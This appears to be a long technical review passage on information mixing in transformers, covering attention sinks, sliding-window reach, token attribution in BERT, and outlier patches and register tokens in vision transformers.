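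Residual connections make the vectors at different positions converge more slowly. In a simple case, every position attends uniformly to the whole sequence, with no mask and with the vectors themselves as values. Without a residual connection, one layer makes all the vectors identical. If a share a of each new vector comes from the residual connection and 1 − a from attention, each layer multiplies the differences between positions by a. After 12 layers, 0.02 percent of the original difference remains if a is 0.5, and 54 percent if a is 0.95.

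With complete collapse, every position would hold the same mixture, so a vector's position would no longer help identify its source. Barbero and colleagues consider this strict condition realistic only in linear systems, but they expect deep models with long contexts to need some way to prevent too much mixing.

### Attention sinks as a brake on mixing

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of a head's attention although it has little meaning. In language models it is usually the first token, often a marker for the start of the sequence. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect a model from over-mixing. For example, the Gemma 7B head described earlier adds almost nothing to a vector when it attends to the marker.

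The path sum shows how an attention sink limits the influence of other tokens on each other. If a head gives the sink a weight of 0.8, at most 0.2 remains for all other tokens. A path with two hops between ordinary tokens through such heads then has a weight of at most 0.04, and one with three hops at most 0.008. The sink also has the most paths to the output. But the first position attends only to itself, so a fixed marker there has the same vectors for every prompt, and the advantage of the earliest position goes largely to a token that carries no information about the prompt.

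To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a biographical passage about Shakespeare and changed the word "greatest" to "best", which kept the number of tokens the same. They then measured how much the hidden vectors changed across positions and layers, with and without the beginning-of-sequence token. Without the token, the change spread much more strongly, and the attention of the heads they plotted became smoother.

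The experiment altered one word in one passage, and it reports its results as heat maps without summary statistics. Removing the marker can also damage a model in other ways. Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters with the marker always in first position. When they removed it after training, the share of heads with a sink fell from 91 percent to nearly zero, but the prediction error rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so the models had largely stopped working. If Gemma depends on its marker in the same way, some of the extra spreading may come from this broader damage.

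Experiments on newly trained models avoid this problem. When small models were each trained on 5 billion tokens, those with 128-token contexts formed almost no sinks and those with longer contexts formed many, though all reached similar training losses. Models trained without a fixed marker still used whatever token came first as a sink in about 65 percent of heads. Both results fit the view that sinks limit mixing, since longer contexts allow more mixing.

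Sinks are also common in large models. Barbero and colleagues report that in Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, almost 80 percent of the attention in a typical prompt falls on the beginning-of-sequence token. They also report that 78.29 percent of the model's 16,128 heads are strong sinks, meaning heads that give that token an average weight above 0.8. They measured this share using the first 64 tokens of each of 170 texts.

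These are different quantities, although the paper cites the same measurements for both. The count of heads alone implies only that the token receives at least 63 percent of all attention. Strong sinks were less common in smaller models of the family, appearing in 46 percent of heads in the 8B model and 73 percent in the 70B model. This matches the prediction that deeper models need more braking, but the three models also differ in width and number of heads.

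Barbero and colleagues go further and argue that sinks are necessary for learning to use long contexts. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *LT2*. They studied looped transformers, which run the same stack of layers several times. In a model that ran 24 layers four times, attention to the first token grew from one pass to the next. They then added a gate that can scale each head's output towards zero. The gate flattened the sinks, and the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 9.87 to 9.39. Heads may well need a way to contribute almost nothing, but a gate can provide it as well as a sink can.

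### Reach and influence with sliding windows

Sliding-window attention makes the gap between possible and actual influence easy to see. Each position attends only to itself and the W − 1 positions before it. Information can still travel further by hopping from window to window. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, express the reach R after each layer as a recurrence:

R(0) = 0
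R(l+1) = R(l) + (W − 1)

After L layers with a window of W tokens, the theoretical receptive field extends L(W − 1) tokens back. With 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, that is 131,040 tokens.

Deng and colleagues estimate how much influence travels such distances if each position attends uniformly within its window. Without residual connections, the random-step argument for stacked convolutions applies again, with L hops of 0 to W − 1 tokens each. The distribution of the total distance approaches a bell curve with mean L(W − 1)/2 and standard deviation √(L(W² − 1)/12). In the example above, the curve is centred 65,520 tokens back, with a standard deviation of about 6,700. The final vector would therefore depend almost entirely on a band of text far back in the sequence and hardly at all on its own token.

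Residual connections change this picture completely. Suppose that each layer forms

new vector = a × old vector + (1 − a) × attention output

A token at distance d needs about d/W hops, rounded up, and each hop multiplies the weight by 1 − a. This gives the bound

influence at distance d ≤ C (1 − a)^⌈d/W⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Deng and colleagues regard values of a between 0.9 and 0.99 as typical of trained models. With a = 0.95, the factor is 0.05 for tokens within one window, 0.0025 for those between one and two windows back, and 0.000125 for those between two and three. If influence below 1 percent counts as negligible, treating the exponent as continuous and setting C to 1 puts the horizon at

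W × ln(100) / ln(20) ≈ 1.5 W

or about 6,300 tokens in the example, compared with a theoretical reach of 131,040. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* comes to the same conclusion, that effective reach grows with W and not with LW, regardless of depth.

The independence from depth does not follow from these assumptions, because C can't stay constant as layers are added. The factor 0.0025 applies to two hops in one specific pair of layers, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. If each layer passes 5 percent of the weight through attention, 48 percent of the total makes two or more hops in 32 layers. With uniform attention in each window, about 17 percent of the weight at the final position starts more than 1.5 windows back. This share is much smaller than the theoretical reach suggests but far from negligible, and it grows with depth unless a moves closer to 1.

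Uniform attention is also a poor description of a trained head. In a window of 512 tokens, it gives each token 1/512 of the attention, so a single layer with a = 0.95 passes on about 0.0001 of any one token's vector. A head that attends only to the relevant token passes on 0.05 of that token's vector. Later layers can also amplify a small component of a vector if it matters for the output. The bound limits the total weight of distant tokens, but a very small weight may be enough to retrieve a particular fact.

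### Tests on windowed and hybrid models

DeLise and Cromelin tested whether models can use information from tokens they can no longer attend to. During generation, a language model stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a cache. The experiment kept only the latest 512 positions, discarding the oldest as each new token arrived. The remaining keys and values were computed while earlier text was still available, so they could contain information from it.

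Each prompt stated a secret code, followed it with filler text and then asked for the code. The researchers compared the model's scores for four possible answers, so chance accuracy was 25 percent. As soon as the code's position was out of direct reach, accuracy was 32 percent for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 47 percent for Qwen2.5 3B, 82 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 97 percent for Mistral 7B and 100 percent for Muse Glimmer 30B, a Meta model from August 2026. When the models processed only the last 512 tokens from scratch, they did little better than chance once those tokens no longer included the code. The successful models must therefore have used information relayed through other positions.

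A harder version defined a marker early in the prompt and placed the code after a second occurrence of that marker. In the hardest cases, at least 512 tokens of filler separated the definition from the code, and the code had also left the cache. The definition was then more than two windows behind the final position, so its influence needed at least three hops to get there. Muse Glimmer still averaged 62.9 percent and Mistral 39.9 percent, while the other three models scored near chance.

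The bound with a = 0.95 assigns a factor of 0.000125 to three hops, but some models can evidently use information that travels this far. The results are consistent with the bound, since a choice among four answers may depend on a very small difference in score. They show that a small path weight can still decide an output. The published designs of Mistral and Muse Glimmer use sliding windows, which may have led them to learn to relay information. But these two models differ from the others in many other ways, and DeLise and Cromelin did not train matched models to isolate the cause.

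Many recent language models are hybrids that combine full-attention layers with more efficient ones, such as sliding-window layers or recurrent layers, which compress the past into a state of fixed size. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies models of about 217 million parameters that alternate the two kinds of layer and were trained on contexts of 16,000 tokens. Restricting the full-attention layers to about 2,048 tokens after training sharply worsened the models' predictions on long texts, while restricting the efficient layers to the same length made little difference.

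For the sliding-window hybrids, the second restriction removed nothing, because their windows were already no longer than 2,048 tokens. The recurrent hybrids are more informative, because their recurrent layers could in principle carry information over any distance but evidently carried little that the predictions needed. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on each layer's final hidden vector to identify a fact planted earlier in the text. Consistent with the first result, its accuracy rose almost entirely at full-attention layers in the middle of the network.

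The first restriction shows the difference between reach and influence especially clearly. An 18-layer hybrid has nine full-attention layers, and with a window of 2,048 tokens each, they can together reach 18,423 tokens back. The theoretical receptive field still covered the entire training context, yet performance on long texts dropped. One reason may be that these layers had learned to fetch distant information in a single step and had not been trained to relay it from layer to layer. The experiment shows how these models carry long-range information, but not whether models trained with short windows throughout could learn to relay it.

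Window size during training also affects what the full-attention layers learn. Qiao and colleagues found that heads specialised in long-range retrieval appeared later in training in hybrids with larger windows. They suggest that a large window already supplies most of what next-token prediction needs, so the full-attention layers gain little from learning to use more distant tokens. The differences in long-context performance between window sizes shrank with more training. *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* reports a similar effect in models that combine sliding windows with recurrent layers, where larger windows hurt performance on long contexts but very small ones hurt performance on short tasks.

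## How much trained models mix, and what stays at its own position

Path sums show how influence can spread through a transformer, but the amount of mixing depends on the trained weights, so researchers have to measure it. Most direct measurements date from 2019 to 2024 and cover BERT and the first vision transformers, which are small by current standards.

### Attention distance in vision transformers

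Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared ResNets with vision transformers of several sizes. They trained most of the models on JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million images, and some on ImageNet alone. To see how far each attention head reaches, they calculated its attention distance:

distance(i) = Σ A(i,j) · d(i,j)

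Here A(i,j) is the attention weight that patch i gives to patch j, d(i,j) is the distance between the two patches in pixels, and the sum runs over all patches j. The result was averaged over 5,000 images.

In the two lowest layers, some heads attended mainly to nearby patches and others to patches all over the image. In the two highest layers, every head attended over long distances. A head that attends uniformly to a 224-pixel image has an attention distance of about 117 pixels, so a long distance does not mean that a head picks out something far away.

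The local heads appear to depend on training data. When the two largest transformers were trained on ImageNet alone, their lowest layers did not develop local attention, and they classified images much less accurately. A smaller model developed local heads even when trained only on ImageNet. Raghu and colleagues conclude that using local information early is important for performance. The evidence is a correlation across a few models, so the missing local heads may be a symptom of too little data rather than the cause of the lower accuracy.

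They also checked whether distant attention leads to different features, using a score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares two sets of vectors computed from the same images. For each set, it builds a table of how similar every pair of images is, and then it measures how well the two tables agree:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) )

K and L are the two tables, and HSIC measures how much they vary together, so CKA resembles a correlation coefficient. In the first layer, the output of the most local heads was most similar to the early layers of a ResNet, and the similarity fell steadily for groups of heads with longer attention distances.

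### Global fields with a strong centre

Attention distance describes one layer at a time. To include the effect of all earlier layers, Raghu and colleagues measured effective receptive fields with gradients, as Luo and colleagues had done for convolutional networks. They took the absolute gradient of the vector at the central position with respect to the input and averaged it over 32 images. The ResNet's receptive fields started small and grew gradually. The vision transformers' fields were larger from the start and became much more global about halfway through the network, but kept a strong peak at the central patch.

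The peak at the central patch comes from the residual connection. In the later attention layers, the researchers found that the central patch dominated the output after the residual addition but not before it. They also compared the length of the vector on the residual connection with the length of what each layer added to it. At patch positions, the layers added a lot in the first half of the network and relatively little in the second, so most of the change to a patch's vector happens early. The class token, an extra position whose final vector the model uses for classification, showed the reverse pattern.

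The simple case used earlier for rank collapse also shows how a field can be global and centred at once. Each layer keeps a share a of the old vector and fills the rest with a uniform average, here over N patches. After L layers, a position's own patch has the weight

a^L + (1 − a^L) / N

and every other patch has the weight (1 − a^L) / N. With a = 0.9 and 196 patches, the own patch holds 53 percent of the weight after 6 layers and 29 percent after 12. By then, 71 percent comes from elsewhere, but 195 patches divide it among themselves and get 0.37 percent each. The position's own patch still outweighs any other single patch by a factor of 78.

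Unlike trained transformers, this model treats near and far patches alike. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields*, measured the fields of final-layer vectors in a range of vision transformers. The central patch again dominated, and nearby patches had more influence than distant ones. When they replaced the learned positional encodings with random numbers, adjacent patches lost their advantage. Random encodings also disrupt the rest of the model, but the result fits the theory, since attention has no other direct way to tell near from far. The residual connection therefore causes the peak at a patch's own position, while the learned encodings cause the preference for its neighbours.

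Some of these models store positional information as numbers added to the attention scores. Kim and colleagues found that, after training, these numbers followed a two-dimensional bell curve around the attending patch in most of the first ten layers. In one 12-layer model, the curve's standard deviation was between 4 and 7 patches, on a grid 14 patches wide. The last two layers showed no such pattern. A larger model had a wider total receptive field than a smaller one after training, but the two did not differ before training.

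### The area that holds most of the influence

In *FFNet*, Yun, Lee and Ro (2024) quantified the size of these receptive fields. They enlarged 50 ImageNet images to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and measured how much each pixel contributed to the central position of the last layer. They found the smallest rectangle that contained a given share of the total contribution.

| Model | Design | 20% of influence | 30% | 50% | 99% |
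|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | Transformer with global attention | 3.7% of image | 8.2% | 24.5% | 98.3% |
| Swin-B | Transformer with attention in local windows | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.6% | 41.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional, 7-by-7 kernels | 2.2% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 64.6% |
| FFNet-3 | Convolutional, kernels up to 7 by 7 | 15.5% | 23.8% | 40.9% | 98.6% |

If every pixel had the same influence, a rectangle holding 50 percent of the influence would cover 50 percent of the image. The lower thresholds show how concentrated the influence is, and the 99 percent threshold shows how far it extends. For DeiT, an early vision transformer, half of the influence comes from a quarter of the image, but reaching 99 percent takes nearly all of it. The influence is strongest across a broad centre and weak everywhere else. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, concentrates half of its influence in 7.9 percent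 of the image.

FFNet-3, which Yun and colleagues designed, contains only convolutions but has a wider effective field than the transformer DeiT at every threshold. Swin, also a transformer, has a narrower field than ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The type of architecture therefore doesn't reliably predict the width of the effective field. The test images were also much larger than the 224 or 256 pixels these models normally process, so the percentages are more useful for comparing the models than for describing them in ordinary use.

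### Class tokens and averaging

A strong central peak shows that a patch still affects the vector at its position, but not that the final vector resembles the patch. Raghu and colleagues tested for resemblance by computing the CKA score between the final vectors at one position and the input patches at every position. In the interior of the image, the transformer's vectors were most similar to their own patch. At the edges, they were similar to other edge patches as well. Final ResNet vectors were about equally similar to patches across a broad area.

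The vision transformers in this comparison used a class token. A model trained instead to classify images from the average of all its final vectors localised much less well. The likely reason is that averaging feeds every final vector directly into the answer, so training pushes each of them to represent the class of the whole image. With a class token, the classifier uses only that token's final vector. The patch positions affect the answer only by supplying information to the class token, and they can do this while keeping their local detail.

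A second experiment supports this explanation. Raghu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the vectors from single positions, using ten labelled images per class. In the top layer of the model trained with averaging, a classifier trained on one position did about as well as one trained on all positions pooled. In the model with a class token, classifiers trained on single patch positions did poorly.

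Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, agree that patch positions stay local through most of the network, but dispute that they do in the last layer. A feature in the fifth layer of ViT-B/16, a 12-layer vision transformer, responds to gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, it was active at the gravel patches and inactive at the lizard. In the last layer, a feature that responded to shopping carts was active fairly evenly across the whole image.

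Researchers tested the last layer by applying the model's class-token classifier, without further training, to the final vector of each patch. It classified 75.75 percent of images correctly on average, and 80.16 percent at the best position, compared with 84.20 percent when applied to the class token as normal. They then kept the class token separate from the patches until the last layer, where it had the same starting value for every image. The model still classified 78.61 percent of images correctly. One layer can therefore gather most of the information needed for classification, and it does so at patch positions as well as at the class token.

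This outcome makes sense despite the training incentive described above. In a model with a class token, nothing uses the patch vectors that leave the last layer, so training does not preserve their local detail. The last layer also applies the same weights at every position. If training makes these weights collect information from the whole image for the class token, they will tend to do the same for the patches.

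The two groups used different models, training data and classifiers, and neither ran a matched comparison that would settle the disagreement. Their results may also be partly compatible, because a vector can gain information about the whole image and still have a high CKA score with its own patch. In either case, patch features can be matched to image locations more safely in a middle layer than in the last layer.

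### Mixing in BERT

For language, the most direct measurement comes from Brunner and colleagues, who introduced a method called Hidden Token Attribution. It calculates what share of a hidden vector's sensitivity belongs to each input token:

share(i → j, l) = ‖∂v(j,l) / ∂v(i,0)‖ / Σ ‖∂v(j,l) / ∂v(k,0)‖

Here v(j,l) is the vector at position j after layer l, and v(i,0) is the starting vector of token i. The numerator is the size of the derivative, which measures how much the hidden vector changes in response to small changes in token i. The denominator sums this quantity over every token k in the input, so the shares add up to 1.

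The researchers applied the method to the 12-layer version of BERT, using 408 pairs of sentences with between 26 and 92 tokens per pair.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has the largest share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After a single layer, a position's own token accounted for less than a third of the measured sensitivity. It was still the largest contributor at every position through the first three layers, and at 70 percent of positions in the last two. From the fourth layer on, nouns, verbs and adjectives mostly kept a larger share at their own positions than words that carry less meaning.

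Most of the mixing was local. The nearest neighbours contributed the most in the first, middle and last layers, although the contribution of distant tokens grew with depth. BERT's architecture does not favour neighbours, so this must be a result of training. In one example, the vector at "strategy" drew on the preceding word, "growth". The vector at "fit", in a sentence about a business that doesn't fit a company's strategy, drew on its neighbours in the early layers. In the last layers it drew on its object, "strategy", and on the matching word in the second sentence of the pair. BERT's class token was an exception. It drew mainly on tokens around the marker between the two sentences, probably because BERT was trained partly to judge whether the second sentence follows the first.

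In *Self-Attention Attribution*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) found a less regular pattern in versions of BERT fine-tuned for particular tasks. They identified the links between tokens that mattered most to a classification and measured their length. In a model that judged the sentiment of single sentences, the links became longer with every layer. In a model that compared two sentences, the links were fairly short in the first two layers and in layers 6 to 8, and longer in the top three. The amount of long-range mixing at a given depth thus depends on the task as well as the architecture.

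### What a gradient share measures

A share of 10.7 percent is a ratio of sensitivities to very small changes, not the proportion of the vector that consists of its own token. Hidden Token Attribution uses the full derivative, which includes influence through attention scores, so a token can have a large share even if little of its content reaches the vector.

The share also depends on the length of the input. Suppose a position's own token always has six times the influence of any other token, whatever the input's length. Its share is 6/15, or 40 percent, in a 10-token input, 6/55, or 11 percent, in a 50-token input, and 1.2 percent in a 500-token input. BERT's median of 10.7 percent is well above the 2 percent that each of 50 equally influential tokens would get, but we can't compare it directly with a figure from longer texts.

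The method also adds the sizes of the derivatives, which discards their directions. If small changes to two tokens push the vector in opposite directions, both count in full, although their effects would cancel if the changes happened together. Replacing one word with another is not a small change, so a derivative may predict its effect badly.

### Recovering a token from a mixed vector

Brunner and colleagues also tested whether a hidden vector still identifies the token at its position. They trained a linear map to recover each token's starting vector from its hidden vector. For each token in sentences held out from training, they then found the starting vector in the same input that was closest to the map's output. Even in the last layer, this match was correct for 93 percent of tokens.

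At 30 percent of positions in that layer, another token has a larger gradient share than the position's own, but the lookup fails for only 7 percent. At least 23 percent of positions must therefore be dominated by another token and still identifiable. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a hidden vector has two entries:

(0.1 × own, 0.9 × other)

The own token has a share of 10 percent, yet a linear map that multiplies the first entry by 10 recovers it exactly. Now suppose that the vector has only one entry:

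0.9 × own + 0.1 × other

Here the position's own token has a share of 90 percent, but no map can recover it exactly without knowing the other token. Recovering a token depends on its signal staying separate from the others, which a gradient share does not measure. BERT's hidden vectors have 768 entries, which leaves plenty of room to keep signals separate.

The lookup is also an easy test because it involves choosing among the tokens of one input, at most 92, which takes fewer than seven bits of information. Identifying the word among BERT's whole vocabulary would be harder. The starting vectors also include positional encodings, so the map may sometimes find the right token using its position rather than the word itself. Brunner and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete, because earlier work had found that BERT discards much of its positional information after the third layer.

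The way a hidden vector encodes its token's identity changes from layer to layer. Without a learned map, hidden vectors remained close to their starting vectors up to about the fourth layer, after which the rate of correct identification fell steadily. A map trained on the first layer identified fewer than 70 percent of tokens in the last two layers, but a map trained on the last layer worked at least as well on nearly all the earlier ones. Maps trained to recover the tokens next to a position were much less successful, so the vector at a position identifies its own token far better than it identifies the neighbours.

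### How much context a prediction needs

Newer evidence concerns the output of language models. A vector may be sensitive to hundreds of tokens even if a few of them would be enough for the prediction. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how few are enough. They define the minimal context length as the smallest number ℓ for which the last ℓ tokens satisfy two conditions:

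- the model's most likely next token is the one that actually follows in the text
- its probability exceeds that of the runner-up by at least 0.2

One study tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on texts including news articles, government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. For each prediction, the researchers hid the earlier text with the attention mask, then uncovered it in steps, starting with the last 32 tokens. For sequences of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens from long documents, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75 to 80 percent of cases. In a 7,000-token text, that is 1.4 percent of the available tokens.

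The figure covers only predictions that the model got right with confidence when it had the full context, so it leaves out harder predictions, which may need distant text more often. It also considers only the single most likely token. Vakilian and colleagues therefore devised a second measure, the shortest context that gives nearly the same probabilities for all possible next tokens. With a loose standard of similarity, short contexts still dominated, though less strongly. With a strict standard, the distribution was much flatter. In shorter documents it was partly U-shaped, meaning that many predictions needed either very little of the text or almost all of it.

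A model may use the rest of its context even when a short part is enough for its prediction. For example, two passages may each support the same prediction, so that hiding one of them does not change the prediction, as with the two inputs to the maximum in the toy model of the first section.

Distant text can still determine the answer to a question about a long document. Vakilian and colleagues compared each token's probability given the full context with its probability given only the last 32 tokens. When the two sets of probabilities differed enough, they boosted the tokens that the full context had made more likely. On questions about stories, this raised the average score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 24.0 to 32.0 for Llama 3 8B and from 33.6 to 38.5 for Qwen2 7B. The models had evidently extracted useful information from the distant text but given it too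 little weight.

These tests shorten the context of a model that has already learned to use a long one. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) instead varies the context during training, from 2 to 128 tokens, on simple short stories. Training loss fell substantially as the context grew, so a model can learn to use more than a few tokens well. The gap between training and test loss also widened, especially for the longest contexts, so part of the improvement did not carry over to new stories.

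These results justify checking recent text first when attributing an output, but not ignoring distant text. Only a minority of predictions depend on distant text, but they include many that people most want to trace, such as an answer drawn from a document thousands of tokens earlier. They are also common enough to affect average performance, as Qiao and colleagues showed with restricted hybrid models.

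### Two readings of a vector's position

Many interpretability methods label a hidden vector with the token at its position. For example, an attention map usually shows one word attending to another, although the model is comparing two vectors that each mix information from multiple tokens. The measurements above support two views of this practice.

On one reading, a hidden vector's position is a workable label for it. A linear map recovers the right input token from 93 percent of BERT's final vectors, and a vector's own token is usually the largest single contributor to it. In vision transformers with a class token, interior patch vectors resemble their own patch more than any other, at least until the last layer. In most cases, no other single token would be a better label, and Brunner and colleagues write that most hidden vectors can be associated with their input token.

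Labeling a vector with the input token at its position can mislead, because the label leaves out most of what the vector depends on. In BERT's last layer, other tokens account for 89 percent of the measured sensitivity at the median position, and at 30 percent of positions the labeled token is not the largest contributor. Brunner and colleagues argue that this strong mixing calls into question reading attention weights as links between words. In vision models, the label is least reliable in the last layer, in models trained with averaging, and at certain background patches that hold information about the whole image.

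Which reading is right depends on what the label is for. If a word's identity survives in a vector, that is enough to tell which word the vector belongs to, but not which word caused a later effect. Suppose a later attention head gives a high weight to the position of "fit" in the example above. The vector there is probably still recognisable as "fit", but by the last layers it has also taken in information from "strategy", and the head may be copying that information. The attention weight and the linear map would both point to "fit", and neither would show which information the head used. A classifier trained to detect a property of a word from its hidden vector has the same weakness, since it may be detecting the property from the context.

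The 93 percent figure may also be weaker evidence for the first reading in current language models. BERT learns to fill in missing words, predicting each one from the final vector at that word's own position, so its training favors keeping a token's identity in place up to the last layer. A model with a causal mask uses the final vector at each position to predict the next token, so its training favors last layers that replace information about the current token with information about the next one.

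## Information stored at positions it did not come from

Even after a lot of mixing, a hidden vector usually keeps enough information about its own token for a linear map to identify that token. But in vision transformers, the vectors of some patches lose much of the information about the patch itself and hold information about the whole image instead.

### High-norm patches

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found such patches in DINOv2, a family of image models that Meta trained without labels. The models' attention maps had isolated bright spots in the background, and the vectors at those spots had a very large norm, or length. In the largest model, most patch vectors had a norm below 100 after the last layer, but 2.37 percent had a norm above 150, and the researchers called these outliers.

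The outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. Only the three largest of the six model sizes had them. They tended to occur at patches nearly identical to their neighbours, such as those in a uniform background. Overwriting such a patch loses little information, because the patches around it hold nearly the same content.

The researchers trained linear models on individual patch vectors to find out what the vectors contain. One model predicted a patch's position in the image, with an accuracy of 41.7 percent for normal patches and 22.8 percent for outliers. Another reconstructed the patch's pixels, with an error of 18.38 for normal patches and 25.23 for outliers. The outliers had therefore lost some of their local information.

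Other linear models had to classify the whole image from a single vector. The table gives the percentage of images they classified correctly on four of the fourteen datasets.

| Vector used | ImageNet | Aircraft types | Car types | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| Random outlier patch | 69.0 | 79.1 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Random normal patch | 65.8 | 17.1 | 10.8 | 18.6 |

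Outlier patches usually lay in the background, yet they predicted the type of car almost as well as the class token did. On ImageNet, their advantage over normal patches was only 3.2 percentage points. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the ImageNet test on a DINOv2 model of the same size and found a wider gap, 68.3 percent for outliers against 50.0 percent for normal patches. These tests show that the information is present in the vectors, but not that the model uses it.

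### Register tokens

Darcet and colleagues propose that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and use them to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. As a remedy, they provide separate storage by adding a few register tokens to the input. These tokens have learned starting vectors and no image content, and the model discards them after the last layer. The idea came from text models, where Memory Transformers (2020) used extra tokens to improve machine translation.

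The researchers trained three kinds of vision transformer with and without registers: DINOv2, DeiT-III, which learns from labelled images, and OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions. With registers, the high-norm patches disappeared from all three. One register was enough to remove the visible spots from DINOv2's attention maps, but the researchers used four because more registers improved classification.

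Accuracy on ordinary tasks changed little. The largest gains came in object discovery, where an algorithm locates objects from a model's patch vectors without labels. On one standard benchmark, the score rose from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 for DeiT-III. For OpenCLIP it fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, so removing the outliers does not always make patch vectors more useful for locating objects.

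### Moving the storage

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers to a few neurons. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, outliers appeared after the feed-forward network of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the outlier positions. To move an outlier, they took the neurons most active at outlier positions, copied each one's highest activation to a chosen position and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the class token's attention both moved to the new position. They could also arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart. An outlier's position therefore has no necessary connection with what its vector contains.

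Jiang and colleagues added a register to a trained model without retraining it. They appended an extra position with a starting vector of zeros and moved the outliers there. In DINOv2 ViT-L/14, a classifier trained on this register identified 84.5 percent of ImageNet images correctly, the same as one trained on an outlier patch. Accuracy was 83.1 percent with a trained register, 85.6 percent with the class token and 73.3 percent with a patch at the centre of the image.

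Moving an outlier onto a patch also hides the patch's own content. The researchers used this as a defence against typographic attacks, in which misleading text in an image causes a wrong classification. Shifting outliers onto the text improved robustness by 43 percent.

Switching the neurons off entirely lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20 percent, so the model depends on the outliers in some way. But a bias in the attention calculation can reportedly replace the outlier token, so the drop doesn't prove that the model needs the image information stored there. The model may mainly need something to attend to, as language models appear to need attention sinks.

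### Which models have outliers

Baxevanakis and colleagues tested whether the original findings hold for other models. They treated the longest 2 percent of each model's vectors as outliers, so every model has outliers by definition, even if they do not form a distinct group. The table shows how often a linear classifier correctly identified ImageNet images from each kind of vector. Swin and PVT have no class token, so the first number for each uses the average of all patch vectors.

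| Model | Class token or average | Outlier patch | Normal patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant | 81.6% | 68.3% | 50.0% |
| DINOv2 small | 74.8% | 57.0% | 55.6% |
| DeiT-III medium | 81.1% | 79.0% | 69.2% |
| OpenCLIP base | 75.8% | 69.5% | 59.2% |
| Swin small | 82.0% | 76.2% | 74.1% |
| PVT-b2 | 80.9% | 63.5% | 69.3% |

Size alone does not determine whether a model stores information this way. DeiT-III medium and OpenCLIP base have fewer than 300 million parameters, yet their outlier patches hold much more information about the image's class than their normal patches do. DINOv2 small has no distinct outliers, and its two kinds of patch differ little in this respect.

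Swin and PVT process an image at several resolutions, and their long vectors behave differently. In PVT-b2, these outliers are less useful for classification than normal patches, but a linear model predicted their positions with 100 percent accuracy. The accuracy would also be this high if the outliers always occurred in the same place, so it does not necessarily show that their vectors encode position especially well.

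Baxevanakis and colleagues also distinguish bright spots in attention maps from high norms, which the original paper treated as the same thing. A bright spot marks a position that the class token attends to strongly, whereas a high norm means that the vector at that position is long. The two coincide in DINOv2 giant, but DINOv2 large has bright spots at patches whose norms are not unusual. Checking the norms can therefore miss patches that distort an attention map.

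A high norm is also an unreliable sign of stored content. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports results from classifiers trained to predict an image's class from individual registers, in models that generate images by removing noise step by step. The classifiers were right about 90 percent of the time for some registers, 40 percent for others and 2 percent for those with the highest norms. In these models, the registers with the highest norms held almost no information about the image's class, while registers with moderate norms held a great deal.

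### Object information in ordinary background patches

Registers remove the high norms, but background patches can still hold information about an object elsewhere in the image. To measure this, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, compared each patch's final vector with the class token's and checked how often the most similar patch lay inside the object's bounding box. It did in 42.7 percent of images for a vision transformer, 41.5 percent for one with registers, and 68.4 percent for a convolutional ResNet, for which they used the average of all positions in place of a class token.

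Next, the researchers masked patches in the input image. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with those most similar to the class token, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Masking the least similar patches first reduced accuracy by up to 60 percent. The classification therefore did not rely on the background pixels, even though the vectors at their positions resembled the class token. Information about the object must have spread to those positions inside the network.

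To test their view that global attention lets object information spread into the background, Shi and colleagues restricted a small vision transformer to attention within local windows. With windows in every layer, the patch most similar to the class token lay on the object in 59.8 percent of images, up from 50.1 percent, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 percent. The increase supports their view. However, similarity does not show that the class token took its information from the background patches, since both may have received it from the object.

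### The patch integration assumption

Researchers often use the class token's attention in the last layer as a map of the image regions behind an output. This relies on what Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call the patch integration assumption: the class token forms its final representation by taking a weighted average of the patch features, with the attention weights showing how much each patch contributes. In a model with registers, the output of the attention step has two parts:

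output = Σ A(i) value(i) over patches + Σ A(j) value(j) over registers

A map of the patches shows only the weights in the first sum. If the second sum dominates, the map can look clean even though the weights it shows account for little of the output.

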